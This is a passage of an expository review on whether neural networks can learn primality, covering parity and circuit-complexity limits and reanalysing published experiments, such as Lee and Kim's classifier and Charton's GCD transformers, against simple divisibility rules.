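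Ordinary algebra solves this easily. Each labelled string gives one linear equation, modulo 2, about which positions are in the secret set. For strings of n bits, about 2n random examples almost certainly give enough equations to find the set, which is about 200 examples for strings of 100 bits.

Each step of gradient training instead averages a quantity over many examples, and the label affects this average only through its correlation with some function of the input. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated. If a function stays between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all 2^n parities add up to at most 1. Its correlation with a typical secret parity is therefore no more than about 2^(−n/2), or 10^−15 for n = 100. The random error in an average over a million examples is about 10^−3, so the correlation is far too small to detect.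 Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the gradient is almost the same for nearly every secret parity.

The argument extends to every statistical-query learner, meaning one that receives only approximate averages over the data. Singhal and colleagues show that, for parities of k out of n positions, a training procedure that receives each example's gradient rounded to b bits needs at least on the order of √C(n, k) / 2^b examples, where C(n, k) is the number of possible secret sets.

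How much the bound explains depends on gradient precision. For 10 positions out of 100, the square root is about 4.2 million, but with 16-bit gradients the bound falls to around 60 examples. The network that Singhal and colleagues trained on this task stayed near 50% accuracy on new strings after 100,000 examples, so their bound is too weak to explain the failure. For 50 positions out of 100, the bound at the same precision is about 5 billion examples.

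The argument depends on averaging. *The subset parity learning problem* extends the impossibility to any architecture of reasonable size and any batch size, but Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that this claim is too broad. If training uses one example at a time and starts from a suitably designed network, it can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parity. Their result does not hold when each step averages over a large batch. The starting network must contain machinery for running the efficient algorithm, so the proof does not describe ordinary training, but it does show that neural networks can in principle learn parity.

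A more basic difference between primality and the parity problem is that primality is a single known function, while the parity result is about a target drawn at random from an enormous family. *The subset parity learning problem* points out that the result does not apply to any one fixed set of positions, since a programmer could build the solution into the starting weights. For the same reason, no theorem of this type can prove that gradient training will fail on primality.

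Some of the steps towards primality resemble parity. When the input is in binary, divisibility by 3 depends on every digit. Among the parities of subsets of the digits, the parity of all the digits correlates most strongly with divisibility by 3, and this correlation is multiplied by √3/2, or about 0.87, with each added digit. It is below half a percent for 40 digits and below one in a million for 100. A network that adjusts its weights in response to such correlations will get almost no early signal about the multiples of 3, whereas the last digit alone identifies the even numbers. The difficulty depends on the architecture, though. A network that reads the digits one at a time only has to keep track of a running remainder, which is 0, 1 or 2.

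### The Möbius function and binary digits

Number theorists have studied the related question of whether any simple function of a number's digits can predict how many prime factors it has. They usually work with the Möbius function, μ. It is 0 if the square of a prime divides the number. Otherwise it is −1 if the number has an odd number of prime factors and +1 if it has an even number. For example, μ(12) = 0, μ(6) = +1 and μ(30) = −1. Every prime has the value −1. The values +1 and −1 are equally common in the long run, so always guessing one of them gives no advantage over always guessing the other.

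A function of the digits with values +1 and −1 correlates with μ if the average of its product with μ stays away from zero as the numbers grow. *On (not) computing the Möbius function using bounded depth circuits* (Green, 2011) proves that no function in the class AC0 correlates with μ. AC0 consists of the functions that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute when the number of layers is fixed and the number of gates grows only polynomially with the number of digits. *On the Fourier-Walsh Spectrum of the Moebius Function* (Bourgain, 2011) proves the same for parities of relatively few digits and for monotone functions, whose output never falls when a digit changes from 0 to 1.

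*Möbius-Pseudorandomness for Algebraic Circuits* (Kalai, Kumar and Volk, 2026) adds several classes to the list. One consists of polynomials in the binary digits, taken modulo 2, that a circuit can compute with few multiplications. If the digits are arranged in a square grid, the determinant of that grid modulo 2 also has a correlation with μ that tends to zero. Even a function that is nontrivial to compute can therefore be useless for this purpose.

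These theorems are about very large numbers. Kalai and colleagues quote a bound by Bourgain of 2^(−n^(1/10)) on the correlation of μ with any parity of the n digits. Even if the bound held at n = 64, it would allow a correlation of 0.35. It is therefore no basis for predicting what a network will do with numbers of the size researchers use in experiments.

Applying results about μ to primality also requires care, because primality correlates with a simple function, the last binary digit. Every even number except 2 is composite, but knowing that a number is even doesn't help predict whether μ is +1 or −1. The theorems concern whether the total number of prime factors is odd or even, while a partial rule for primality can rule out a number by finding just one factor. A network can also beat chance on μ, for instance by outputting 0 whenever the last two binary digits are 0, because 4 then divides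 the number. Conversely, even a perfect primality test hardly correlates with μ, because primes are too rare to affect the average much.

The mathematician Peter Sarnak asked whether every function computable in polynomial time fails to correlate with μ. Kalai and colleagues observe that a yes would rule out any fast algorithm for factoring, and that Sarnak expected a no because he believes such an algorithm exists. The question is still unresolved for much smaller classes of functions. In November 2026, Kalai and colleagues listed it as open for AC0 circuits with extra gates that count modulo a fixed prime.

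### One pass through a fixed number of layers

A network may also be limited in what it can compute, however it is trained. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers regardless of how many digits the input has. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that if the precision of its arithmetic grows only with the logarithm of the input length, everything it computes in one pass is in the class TC0. This class is AC0 plus majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. The limit does not apply in the same way to a model that writes out intermediate steps, because each step adds another pass.

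TC0 circuits can compute a strong partial rule for primality. They can multiply and divide, and can test many divisors at the same time, so they can divide a number by every prime up to, say, the cube of its number of digits. The Fermat and Miller–Rabin tests are harder to fit in TC0 because they use repeated squaring, and each squaring uses the result of the one before. The number of squarings grows with the number of digits, so a circuit of fixed depth would need some way to avoid doing them in sequence.

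Miller's deterministic version of the test does not provide one. A circuit could try all the bases in parallel, but the chain of squarings for each base is as long as before.

Eric Allender, Michael Saks and Igor Shparlinski proved in 2001 that primality is not in AC0[p] for any prime p. AC0[p] is AC0 with added gates that check whether the number of ones among their inputs is divisible by p. The proof shows that a small circuit of fixed depth could compute majority if it had access to a primality test. Alexander Razborov and Roman Smolensky had already shown that AC0[p] circuits cannot compute majority, so these circuits cannot test primality either. *Lower bounds for the state complexity of probabilistic languages* (2019) calls the 2001 result the best lower bound for primality from circuit theory.

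This proof does not limit transformers, because it shows only that primality is at least as hard as majority, and TC0 circuits already have majority gates. A proof that primality lies outside TC0 would need a different method, and such methods are scarce. According to *Tight Correlation Bounds for Circuits Between AC0 and TC0* (2023), the best general lower bound for TC0 circuits still dated from 1993. It shows only that computing parity takes slightly more than linear size, and the margin shrinks as the depth increases. A modest improvement of this bound for certain other problems would separate TC0 from the larger class NC1, whose circuits may grow deeper as the input gets longer. The Möbius results of November 2026 do not extend to TC0, so they do not change what is known about whether primality lies in it.

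All these classes describe behaviour as the number of digits grows without limit. They rule out nothing for a fixed range, and a shallow network can carry out trial division exactly for numbers up to 10^12. Every composite number in that range is divisible by at least one of the 78,498 primes up to one million. For each of these primes p, one unit can add up the remainders modulo p of the powers of 2 that make up the number in binary. Numbers in this range have at most 40 binary digits, so the sum is always less than 40p, and p divides the number exactly when the sum is one of the 40 multiples of p from 0 to 39p. Three ReLU units can check each multiple, using the formula from Chatterjee and Sudijono's construction.

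This network has two hidden layers and about 31 million weights and biases, slightly fewer than the 35 million parameters of the earlier network, which could store less than a thousandth of the table of primes. It correctly classifies every number between one million and 10^12, but below one million it would label primes as composite, since each is a multiple of itself. At this size, if a trained network with enough units and suitable connections fails to separate primes from composites, the cause is the training and not a limit on what a shallow network can compute.

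## Networks trained directly on primality

A network can test primality exactly over a limited range if someone sets its weights by hand. The two-layer divider described above does this for numbers between one million and 10^12. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) specifies a small transformer that outputs the smallest prime factor of any number n up to 99,999. The transformer multiplies each decimal digit by its place value and adds the results to recover n. A layer of 65 units, one for each prime p up to 316, then computes n/p, and each unit responds only if its result is a whole number. The network outputs the smallest prime whose unit responds, or n itself if none does.

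Published scores for networks trained on primality range from 0.1% to almost 99%, but the encodings, tests and measures differ too much for the scores to be compared directly. Several are worse than the score a network would get by always answering "composite".

### A network with ready-made divisors

The score of almost 99% comes from *A Compositional Neural-network Solution to Prime-number Testing* (Egri and Shultz, 2006). Egri and Shultz used the numbers from 21 to 360, written as nine binary digits. They trained 19 small networks, each to detect divisibility by a different number from 2 to 20. They then trained a main network on 90% of the numbers. During this training, the procedure could add new units or the small networks to the main network, depending on which best matched the remaining error.

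On the 34 numbers left out of training, the main network was right 98.7% of the time, averaged over 20 runs. When Egri and Shultz scrambled the weights inside the modules, the score fell to 75.1%, and with no modules it was 73.1%. They point out that always answering "composite" would score 81% on this range, which is better than both control versions.

In 17 of the 20 runs, the main network added modules for 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, in that order. It needed no module for 2 because the last binary digit identifies even numbers. Stopping at 17 was correct because every composite below 361 (19 × 19) has a prime factor no larger than 17.

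The output unit adds up the modules' answers, each multiplied by a weight. For a prime, the total is about 3.5, which means "prime". If 3, 5, 7, 11 or 13 divides the number, the contribution from that divisor's module changes by about 7 and the total becomes negative. The module for 17 has a much smaller weight, 1.9, which is not enough to change the answer. It is the only module that can detect 289 (17 × 17) and 323 (17 × 19), although Egri and Shultz mention only 289. They suggest that the network handles 289 through its small direct connections from the other binary digits, which would be closer to storing an exception than to dividing.

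The held-out test is also weaker than it looks. Egri and Shultz trained the modules on numbers from 2 to 360 and mention no held-out numbers at that stage. So the module for 3 had probably already received the right answer for every number in the later test. A module that had memorised 359 answers would have worked just as well. The experiment shows that a network can learn to combine answers about divisibility, but not that it can learn to divide.

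### Two failures that say little about primes

The score of 0.1% comes from *Deep-Learning the Landscape* (2017), by the mathematical physicist Yang-Hui He. His network was given a position i and had to output the i-th prime (97 for i = 25), rather than classify numbers. He trained and tested it on the same 5,000 primes, the first 5,000, and five outputs were correct after rounding. Giving the network all the earlier primes as input did not help.

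Since the test used the training examples, a network could have scored 100% by memorising them. A list of the first 5,000 primes takes only about 23,000 bits, which some 6,500 parameters could store at 3.6 bits each. The low score therefore shows that the network neither memorised the primes nor found a rule. The task is also hard because the outputs go up to 48,611, and a smooth curve that passes close to every prime will hit only a few exactly.

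In *Machine Learning of the Prime Distribution*, Kolpakov and Rocke compare this result with their own and offer both as support for their claim that primes are unlearnable. They used all the integers of up to 18 binary digits and then all those of up to 24, training their XGBoost model on four fifths of the numbers and testing it on the rest. They report a "true positive rate" of about 3.0% at 18 digits and 2.2% at 24, and conclude that the rate declines as numbers grow.

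These percentages are shares of all the numbers, not just of the primes. Only 6.4% of the integers of up to 24 digits are prime, so even a perfect classifier would score 6.4% on this measure. Dividing by the share of primes gives the recall, which rises slightly from 33.7% at 18 digits to 34.8% at 24. But the model also labels 30.0% of the composites as prime at 18 digits and 32.1% at 24, so its answer hardly depends on whether the number is prime. At 24 digits its accuracy is 65.8%, while always answering "composite" would score 93.6%.

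Calling a number prime whenever its last binary digit is 1 is a much simpler rule than the trained model, and it does better. It identifies every prime except 2 and misclassifies 47% of the composites as prime. A single decision tree can express this rule with one split, and the last digit was among the inputs. The trained model most likely missed it because of something in the set-up, since neither the supposed randomness of the primes nor the difficulty of division can explain the failure.

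### Predicting primes from their neighbours

Two experiments from 2025 give the network only information about nearby numbers, not the number itself. In *Machine Learnability as a Measure of Order in Aperiodic Sequences*, Dodgson, Joedhitya and colleagues (2025) used Ulam spirals, which are pictures made by writing the whole numbers in a square spiral and colouring the primes white. They cut the pictures into blocks of 256 × 256 pixels, hid 70% of the pixels at random and trained an image network to restore the whole block. They did this separately for seven ranges of numbers, the highest ending at 500 million.

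Networks trained and tested on the lowest range, below 25 million, were 87.7% accurate, compared with 90.4% in the highest range. Dodgson and colleagues acknowledge that an all-black picture scores between 94% and 96%, but they take the rise as a sign that the primes become more orderly and easier to learn at larger sizes.

A simpler explanation is that the networks coloured fewer pixels white in the highest range than in the lowest. Calculated from the reported precision and recall, the share fell from about 12% to about 7%. Because primes are rare, colouring fewer pixels white improves accuracy even if the networks choose those pixels no better. Between the two ranges, recall for primes fell from 46% to 26% and precision fell from 24.3% to 19.3%.

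The precision figures are close to those of the rule about 2, 3 and 5. Numbers not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 are prime 23.5% of the time below 25 million and 18.8% of the time between 400 and 500 million. A network that coloured a random selection of these numbers white would have the same precision, so the results give little reason to think the networks found a deeper pattern. If the scores cover the whole block, as the training target did, they are even worse, because a program that only copied the visible white pixels would find about 30% of the primes with 100% precision.

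Breccia, Gerace and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Transformer Learnability on the Arithmetic Sequence of Rooted Trees*, replaced each number with a tree that records the shape of its factorisation but not the primes. All primes have the same tree, and 6, 10, 14 and 15 share another. They trained a GPT-2 model on the trees of the first 10^11 numbers, in order, to predict what comes next. It predicted about 40% of the trees correctly, well above the accuracy of a simpler statistical model. Its accuracy stayed stable on numbers between 10^13 and 10^15.

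The model also gave a lower likelihood to sequences with more than three consecutive squarefree numbers (numbers not divisible by the square of any prime). Such a run is impossible, because one of any four consecutive numbers is a multiple of 4. A model can infer from the preceding trees where the multiples of 4 fall, and this pattern is the same however large the numbers are. A partial rule based on small divisors would therefore produce stable accuracy far beyond the training range, although the model may have learned something deeper.

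### Encodings that give away the remainder

How hard it is to learn even one small divisor depends on the encoding. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of integers based on residue classes via modern deep learning algorithms*, did not train on primality but on remainders modulo 2 and 3, for numbers below 2^32. A small network with layers of 64 and 32 units gave these accuracies:

| Input | Remainder modulo 2 | Remainder modulo 3 |
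|---|---|---|
| The number as a single value | 50.1% | 33.4% |
| Binary digits | 100% | 39.6% |
| Base-3 digits | 53.7% | 100% |
| Decimal digits | 86.4% | 34.3% |
| Decimal digits and their sum | not tested | 33.5% |
| Decimal digits and the sum's remainder modulo 3 | not tested | 100% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33.3% |

The network reached perfect accuracy only when one of its inputs contained the answer. Given a number's decimal digits, it could not find the remainder modulo 3 even when the inputs also included the digit sum.

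BERT, a much larger pretrained language model, scored 33.6% on the digits alone and 100% once it also received their sum. Wu and colleagues explain that BERT has a separate list of trained values for each possible sum. A ten-digit number has a digit sum of at most 90, so the model needs to store only a few dozen answers. This is a small lookup table, and the person who supplied the sum had already reduced four billion inputs to its few entries.

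Wu and colleagues also fitted a formula made of sines and cosines to 150 examples and got every test number right. For remainders modulo 3 the fitted formula is

1 − 0.577 sin(2πx/3) − cos(2πx/3),

which equals 0, 1 and 2 when x is 0, 1 and 2, and then repeats. The functions repeat every three numbers because the researchers chose them to, so the examples only had to settle three values.

A network may use very few remainders even when the encoding contains many. *Studying number theory with deep learning* (2025) describes transformers that were given the remainders of numbers up to 10^13 modulo the first 100 primes and trained to predict whether each number is squarefree. After two passes through the training data, accuracy was 70.64%, compared with 60.79% for always answering "squarefree". Longer training in variants of the experiment did not improve accuracy.

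Calling every odd number squarefree and every even number not squarefree would score 70.3%. About 81% of odd numbers are squarefree but only 41% of even numbers are, because half of even numbers are multiples of 4. One of the 100 remainders, the remainder after division by 2, therefore accounts for almost all of the improvement. A similar rule fits the result for the Möbius function, where the transformers scored 50.98%. Answering 0 for even numbers and always the same sign for odd ones gives 50.0%, and also answering 0 for multiples of 3 gives 51.5%.

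### Lee and Kim's classifier

Lee and Kim report results that look far better. They trained on the numbers up to one million and tested on the next two million. An image network took each number's position in a grid of 150 × 150 × 150 cells as input, and a transformer then processed the numbers in sequences, usually of 15. They report that the combined network correctly identifies 99.94% of the primes and 79.0% of the composites.

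They do not compare the network with a simple rule. The figures for the rule in the table below were calculated separately, using the counts given earlier.

| Measure | Lee and Kim's network | "Prime unless 2, 3 or 5 divides it" | The same rule if 7.2% of the numbers are prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall for primes | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall for composites | 79.0% | 78.8% | 79.0% |
| Precision for primes | 27.0% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
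| Accuracy | 80.6% | 80.2% | 80.5% |

The last column uses a prime share of about 7.2% because the reported figures are consistent with one another only at that share. The true share in this range is 6.9%, but the density of primes just above one million is 7.2%, so the figures may come mainly from the lower end of the range. With the 7.2% share, the rule matches every measure to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

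In an appendix, Lee and Kim test the network on the numbers from four million to six million. They report a precision of 24% for primes and a recall of 78% for composites, close to the 24.3% and 78.4% that the rule gives. They must have used a larger grid, because one with a side of 150 has only 3,375,000 cells, but they do not give its size.

The grid also explains why the network would stop at 5. The last coordinate is enough to identify multiples of 2, 3 and 5. The last two coordinates together give the remainder modulo 22,500, which does not help with 7 because 22,500 has no prime factors other than 2, 3 and 5. To recognise multiples of 7, the network also needs the first coordinate, which runs from 0 to 44 in the training numbers and from 44 to 133 in the test numbers. More than 99% of the test numbers therefore have a first coordinate that never occurred in training.

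Changing the side of the grid would test this explanation. With a side of 210, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, the last coordinate would also reveal multiples of 7, which should raise the recall for composites to about 83%. A grid with a side of 149, a prime, is large enough for the same three million numbers, but its last coordinate reveals nothing about divisibility by 2, 3 or 5. If the network still scored 79% with that grid, the explanation would be wrong.

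The rule also fits Lee and Kim's finding that recall peaked before the network had received 5% of the training numbers. Even 50,000 numbers give about 333 examples for each of the 150 positions on the last axis, which is plenty to learn which positions contain no primes.

They also gave mistakes on primes extra weight in training, to keep the network from always answering "composite". With a weight of 3 it found no primes, at 5 it began to find some, and between 7 and 25 the results hardly changed. In the training range, 29% of the numbers that pass the rule are prime, so calling all of them prime becomes the better choice once the weight exceeds about 2.4. No weight makes it worthwhile to call an even number prime. A network following the rule should therefore switch once and then plateau, although the real switch came somewhat later than 2.4. If the network had weaker evidence about other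 divisors, it should accept more composites as the weight increased.

Another clue is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random prime gets a higher output than a random composite, with ties counting as half. Lee and Kim report 0.895. A network with only two output levels, one for numbers that it accepts and one for numbers that it rejects, would have an area equal to the average of its two recalls, which is also 0.895. So among the numbers that the network accepts, its output does not seem to separate primes from composites at all. (If Lee and Kim calculated the area from yes-or-no answers, the agreement is automatic and adds nothing.)

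When Lee and Kim removed the transformer, so that the network classified one number at a time, recall for composites fell. The rule needs only one number at a time, so it does not explain this drop.

The other mismatch concerns products of exactly two primes. Lee and Kim report that the network wrongly accepts 71% of them, while the rule accepts about 61%. For products of three primes, the figures are 30% and about 25%. However, the reported rates are inconsistent with the rest of the paper. The test range contains about 391,000 products of two primes and 493,000 products of three. Accepting 71% and 30% of these would produce about 426,000 errors, before counting any numbers with more factors. A recall of 79.0% for composites allows only about 390,000 errors, and the rule makes 395,016. Dividing the reported rates by 1.17 would bring the total number of errors they imply to within 1% of the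 rule's, so Lee and Kim may have calculated the percentages from the wrong totals.

Matching totals do not prove that the network applies this rule to each number, since a different procedure could make a similar number of errors on different composites. But the scores are not evidence that the network checks more than three divisors.

### Why a new starting point changed nothing

Lee and Kim argue from several further runs that the network does not use a sieve and may have recognised deeper mathematical properties. In one run, they left the numbers below 10,000 out of the training set, so the network never received the small primes as examples. The results barely changed. But the training set still contained hundreds of thousands of multiples of 2, 3 and 5, so the network could still learn which positions never contain a prime.

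In another run, Lee and Kim trained the network only on numbers up to 100,000, and its performance on the test range fell only slightly. They reason that a network that had learned to sieve would have done much worse, because every composite up to 100,000 has a prime factor of at most 316, while the smallest prime factor of a composite in the test range can be as large as 1,723. But a sieve that stopped at 316 would still reject about 97% of the composites in the test range. Even with the full training set, the network rejected only 79%, so it had never learned most of the sieve. Lee and Kim are right that the network does not carry out a complete sieve, but its scores match those of a sieve that stops after three steps.

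They also reversed the order, training on the numbers from two to three million and testing on those below two million, and got similar results. The rule predicts this similarity, since its recall for composites below two million is 79.2%.

Lee and Kim also trained new networks on the first million numbers after 10^8 and after 10^12, and tested each network on the next two million. The results were again similar, which they take as evidence that the method works broadly.

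A number near 10^8 doesn't fit in a grid of 3,375,000 cells, so the network must have received only the number's distance from the starting point, such as 11 for 100,000,011. The multiples of 2, 3 and 5 form a pattern that repeats every 30 numbers, so moving the starting point shifts the pattern along the grid without changing its shape. For example, position 11 on the last axis contains the primes 11 and 311 when the count starts at 0, but only multiples of 3 when it starts at 10^8. Position 9 changes from containing only multiples of 3 to containing numbers that can be prime. There are always 40 positions that can contain primes, and each new network had a million labelled examples from which to find them.

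So the rule predicts almost the same recall at every starting point: 100% for primes throughout, and 78.8%, 77.5% and 76.1% for composites at 0, 10^8 and 10^12. Its precision would fall much more, from 26% to 20% and then 14%, because primes become rarer, but Lee and Kim judge their runs mainly by recall. (A network trained at 0 and moved to 10^8 without retraining should miss about half of the primes, but they did not try this.)

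### Prime families at 10^16

*Neural Prime Sieves*, by Manik Kakkar, reports a test on much larger numbers. Given a known prime p, its network of 1.25 million parameters predicts whether p belongs to each of seven families. The two most important here are the twin primes and the isolated primes, for which neither p − 2 nor p + 2 is prime. Every prime belongs to exactly one of these two families, but the network has a separate output for each.

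Kakkar trained the network on 200,000 primes between 10^7 and 10^9. Recall for twin primes fell from 0.94 at 5 × 10^8 to 0.53 at 10^16. Isolated primes were the only family for which recall improved, from 0.81 to 0.98 over the same range.

Kakkar sees this improvement as the clearest evidence that the network learned real arithmetic. Isolated primes become more common at larger sizes, in line with a conjecture by Hardy and Littlewood, but this alone cannot raise recall, so Kakkar concludes that the network's boundary between the families must have become sharper.

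This does not follow, because recall for a class also rises if the network assigns more primes to that class. If the two outputs are treated as opposite answers, the network labelled about 71% of the primes as isolated at 5 × 10^8 and about 95% at 10^16, while the true share rose only from 87% to 93%. A drift towards "isolated" therefore explains the direction of both changes. The average of the two recalls fell from 0.88 to 0.76, whereas it would have risen if the network were getting better at telling the families apart.

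The inputs make part of the task trivial. They include the remainders of p modulo every prime up to 37 and the gap between p and the previous prime. A gap of 2 means that p − 2 is prime, which identifies half of all twin primes. For the other half, the network has to judge whether p + 2 is prime, and the remainders determine whether any prime up to 37 divides it.

A fixed rule can use exactly this information by classifying p as a twin if the gap is 2 or if no prime up to 37 divides p + 2. The rule's recall, given below, is calculated separately from the share of twins in Kakkar's samples.

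| Size of p | Network: twin | Network: isolated | Network: average | Fixed rule: twin | Fixed rule: isolated | Fixed rule: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^8 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 10^12 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 10^16 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The fixed rule beats the network for both families near the training range, and the rule's scores hardly change as the numbers get larger. By 10^16 the network is using almost nothing but the gap, since its scores are close to the 0.50 and 1.00 that a program would get by answering "twin" only when the gap was 2. Another of Kakkar's versions, trained with a different measure of error, scores exactly 0.50 and 1.00 at 10^12.

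Kakkar argues that a smooth decline in recall at larger sizes is a sign of learning, because a network that had only memorised would show flat or erratic recall. But a network that had learned to use the remainders properly would also have nearly flat recall, because the remainders mean the same thing at every size. XGBoost, trained on the same inputs, has recall much closer to flat. At 10^12 its recall is 0.96 for twins and 0.84 for isolated primes, almost the same as the fixed rule's. Kakkar attributes this steady recall to labelling too many primes as twins, but the fixed rule does that too, because it cannot detect factors of p + 2 above 37.

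The network has the same weakness, more severely, on safe primes, which are primes p for which (p − 1)/2 is also prime. The inputs are enough to tell whether any prime up to 37 divides (p − 1)/2, so a rule based on small divisors would again find every safe prime at any size. The network's recall for safe primes fell from 0.997 at 5 × 10^8 to 0.077 at 10^16. In three further runs from different random starting weights, recall averaged 0.31.

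The cause of the drift is uncertain. The inputs include the logarithm of p and its number of digits, although Kakkar describes them as free of information about absolute size. The logarithm, as scaled for the network, is at most 0.41 in training and reaches 0.74 at 10^16. The average gap between primes also rises, from at most 21 in training to about 37 at 10^16. Either change could make the network more likely to answer "isolated". Kakkar measured the effect of removing each group of inputs only near 5 × 10^8, where the drift had not yet begun, so the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

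## Reading the learned rule from the errors

Two procedures can be equally accurate but fail on different numbers, so a network that scores the same as a simple rule may still be following a different one. The specific inputs a network gets wrong are therefore better evidence of the rule it learned than the number of errors. Every procedure short of a general test fails on a particular set of inputs, called its error signature, and a network that follows the procedure will fail on the same set.

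For primality, the signatures of the main candidates are easy to tell apart:

| Procedure | Where it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stored training answers, with a guess for all other numbers | Unseen numbers of every kind, whenever the guess is wrong | 1,000,003, if it is absent from training and the guess is "composite" |
| Division by 2, 3 and 5 | Composites with no prime factor below 7 | 1,000,001 = 101 × 9,901 |
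| Division by every prime below 100 | Composites with no prime factor below 100 | 10,403 = 101 × 103 |
| Fermat test with every base | Carmichael numbers | 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 |
| General test | Nowhere | None |

A single number can separate two procedures. The Fermat test accepts 561 as prime, but trial division by 2, 3 and 5 rejects it because it is divisible by 3. Trial division by these primes accepts 1,000,001, which the Fermat test rejects. The number 1,729 = 7 × 13 × 19 doesn't separate the two procedures, because it is a Carmichael number with no factor of 2, 3 or 5, so both accept it.

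A wrong primality label is only one bit, so one mistake reveals little about its cause. Researchers have to sort many mistakes by a property that the suspected rule depends on. A network that only divides by 2, 3 and 5 should label as prime every composite whose smallest prime factor is 7, and none whose smallest is 5. Lee and Kim sorted their false positives by the number of prime factors, which is a less direct test of that rule. Researchers also cannot use this method on a network that makes no mistakes, so it cannot show whether such a network uses trial division or another general test.

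Errors reveal more about the learned rule when a task has many possible answers, because a wrong answer can show what the network calculated. The most detailed studies of errors use such tasks.

### The greatest common divisor

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers is the largest whole number that divides both. For 160 and 120 it is 40. Charton (2024), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained small transformers to find the GCD of pairs of numbers up to one million. The networks received both numbers as digits in some base and wrote the answer in the same base. Every training example was new, and because there are 10^12 possible pairs, almost none of the training pairs reappeared in the tests.

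In base 10, the best network predicted the GCD correctly for 84.7% of random pairs. On a second test that Charton built, with about 1,000 pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100, it could correctly predict only 13 of the 100 GCDs. The two results differ because most random pairs have a small GCD. The probability that the GCD is k is 6/(π²k²), which is 61% for k = 1 and 15% for k = 2, but only 0.006% for k = 100.

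The wrong answers were regular. Pairs with the same GCD got the same answer 99.9% of the time. In base 10, the network answered 1 when the GCD was 7, 4 when it was 12, 5 when it was 15 and 10 when it was 30. Charton's explanation is that the network in effect has a list of divisors and answers with the largest one that divides both inputs. In base 10, the list consists of the products of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 with 1, 5 or 25, 13 of which are no larger than 100.

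All these divisors have only 2 and 5 as prime factors, so the last few decimal digits are enough to test for them. The list changes with the base's prime factors. In base 31 it contains only 1 and 31, and the network is barely better than one that always outputs 1.

The rule also predicts each network's accuracy. In base 15, for example, the network should be right whenever the GCD has no prime factors except 3 and 5. Adding up the probabilities of all such GCDs gives

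(6/π²) × (9/8) × (25/24) = 71.2%,

and the measured accuracy was 71.7%. Charton's own formula gives 80.3% for this base, because it combines the probabilities wrongly when a base has more than one prime factor. The explanation therefore fits the measurements better than the paper reports. The predictions in this table come from the direct sum:

| Base | Prime factors of the base | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | GCDs right, out of 100 |
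|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 81.1% | 81.6% | 7 |
| 10 | 2, 5 | 84.4% | 84.7% | 13 |
| 15 | 3, 5 | 71.2% | 71.7% | 9 |
| 30 | 2, 3, 5 | 95.0% | 94.7% | 27 |
| 31 | 31 | 60.9% | 61.3% | 2 |
| 420 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 97.0% | 96.8% | 38 |

The base-30 network shows how a held-out test can mislead. It is right on almost 95% of new pairs but fails on every GCD that is a multiple of 7, 11 or any larger prime.

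The errors also rule out the standard method, Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly replaces the larger number with its remainder on division by the smaller. A network that could carry out only a few steps of this algorithm would fail on pairs that need many divisions, whatever their GCD. Charton's base-2 networks fail even on 7 and 14, a pair that needs only one division.

A shortage of memory cannot explain the failures either. Charton tested networks with 300,000 to more than 700 million parameters. Accuracy stayed at about 61% in base 31 and between 93% and 95% in base 30.

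With large bases and long training, the list grew to include primes that do not divide the base. One network in base 1000 could predict 13 GCDs after about 25 million examples, then made no visible progress for a long time. Its accuracy on pairs with a GCD of 3 was 0.2% after 56 million examples and 93% after 58 million. It then learned to predict multiples of 3, bringing the total to 22 GCDs. Charton compares this to grokking, but notes that the network could not have fitted its training examples beforehand because each one was new. He describes the process as a sieve in which each new prime splits every existing class of pairs into multiples and non-multiples of that prime.

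### How the training distribution changes the list

When Charton drew the training numbers uniformly up to one million, 90% of them were above 100,000, so the networks almost never received an easy pair such as 6 and 9. He then changed the training numbers so that one-digit numbers were as common as six-digit ones, and kept the tests the same. The base-10 network now got 48 GCDs right instead of 13, and the best network, which used base 2401, got 73.

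The 27 GCDs that the best network still missed fit the same rule. They are the 16 primes from 29 to 97, eight numbers that are one of those primes times 2 or 3, and the numbers 49, 81 and 98. The network answered 7 for 49, 27 for 81, and 14 for 98.

Charton next made large GCDs more common in training by sampling each GCD k with probability proportional to 1/k instead of 1/k². The best networks then got 91 of the 100 GCDs right and missed only the nine primes above 53. Their accuracy on random pairs fell slightly, however. In base 2025 it went from 99.0% to 97.9% while the number of correct GCDs rose from 70 to 91, so choosing by accuracy alone would select the network that gets fewer GCDs right.

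When all GCDs were equally common in the training set, the accuracy of one base-10 network on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% after another 300,000 examples, and to 4% after 300,000 more. The network still sorted the pairs correctly, and the large drop came from a change in its label for one class, the pairs whose GCD was not a multiple of 2 or 5. It labelled all of these pairs 1 at the first measurement and 73 at the third. Those two GCDs were equally common in the training set, so neither was a better guess.

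Networks make regular errors in other arithmetic too. In *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025), one network output 19 for all 10,012 test samples whose correct answer was 91, though only 512 of those samples were distinct.

### The Möbius function and squarefree numbers

The transformers in *Studying number theory with deep learning* were given a number's remainders modulo the first 100 primes. They predicted whether the number was squarefree with 70.64% accuracy and the value of its Möbius function with 50.98% accuracy. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 60.79% and 39.2%. The mathematician David Lowry-Duda wanted to know what rule produced these modest gains.

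He had chosen the remainders to hide the obvious solution, which is to detect multiples of 4, 9 and 25 and call all other numbers squarefree. A network that receives ordinary digits can learn this rule, which is right about 97% of the time. Remainders modulo primes do not show directly whether 4 divides a number, since 4 and 6 both leave remainder 0 modulo 2. To find out, a network would have to combine many remainders and reconstruct the number.

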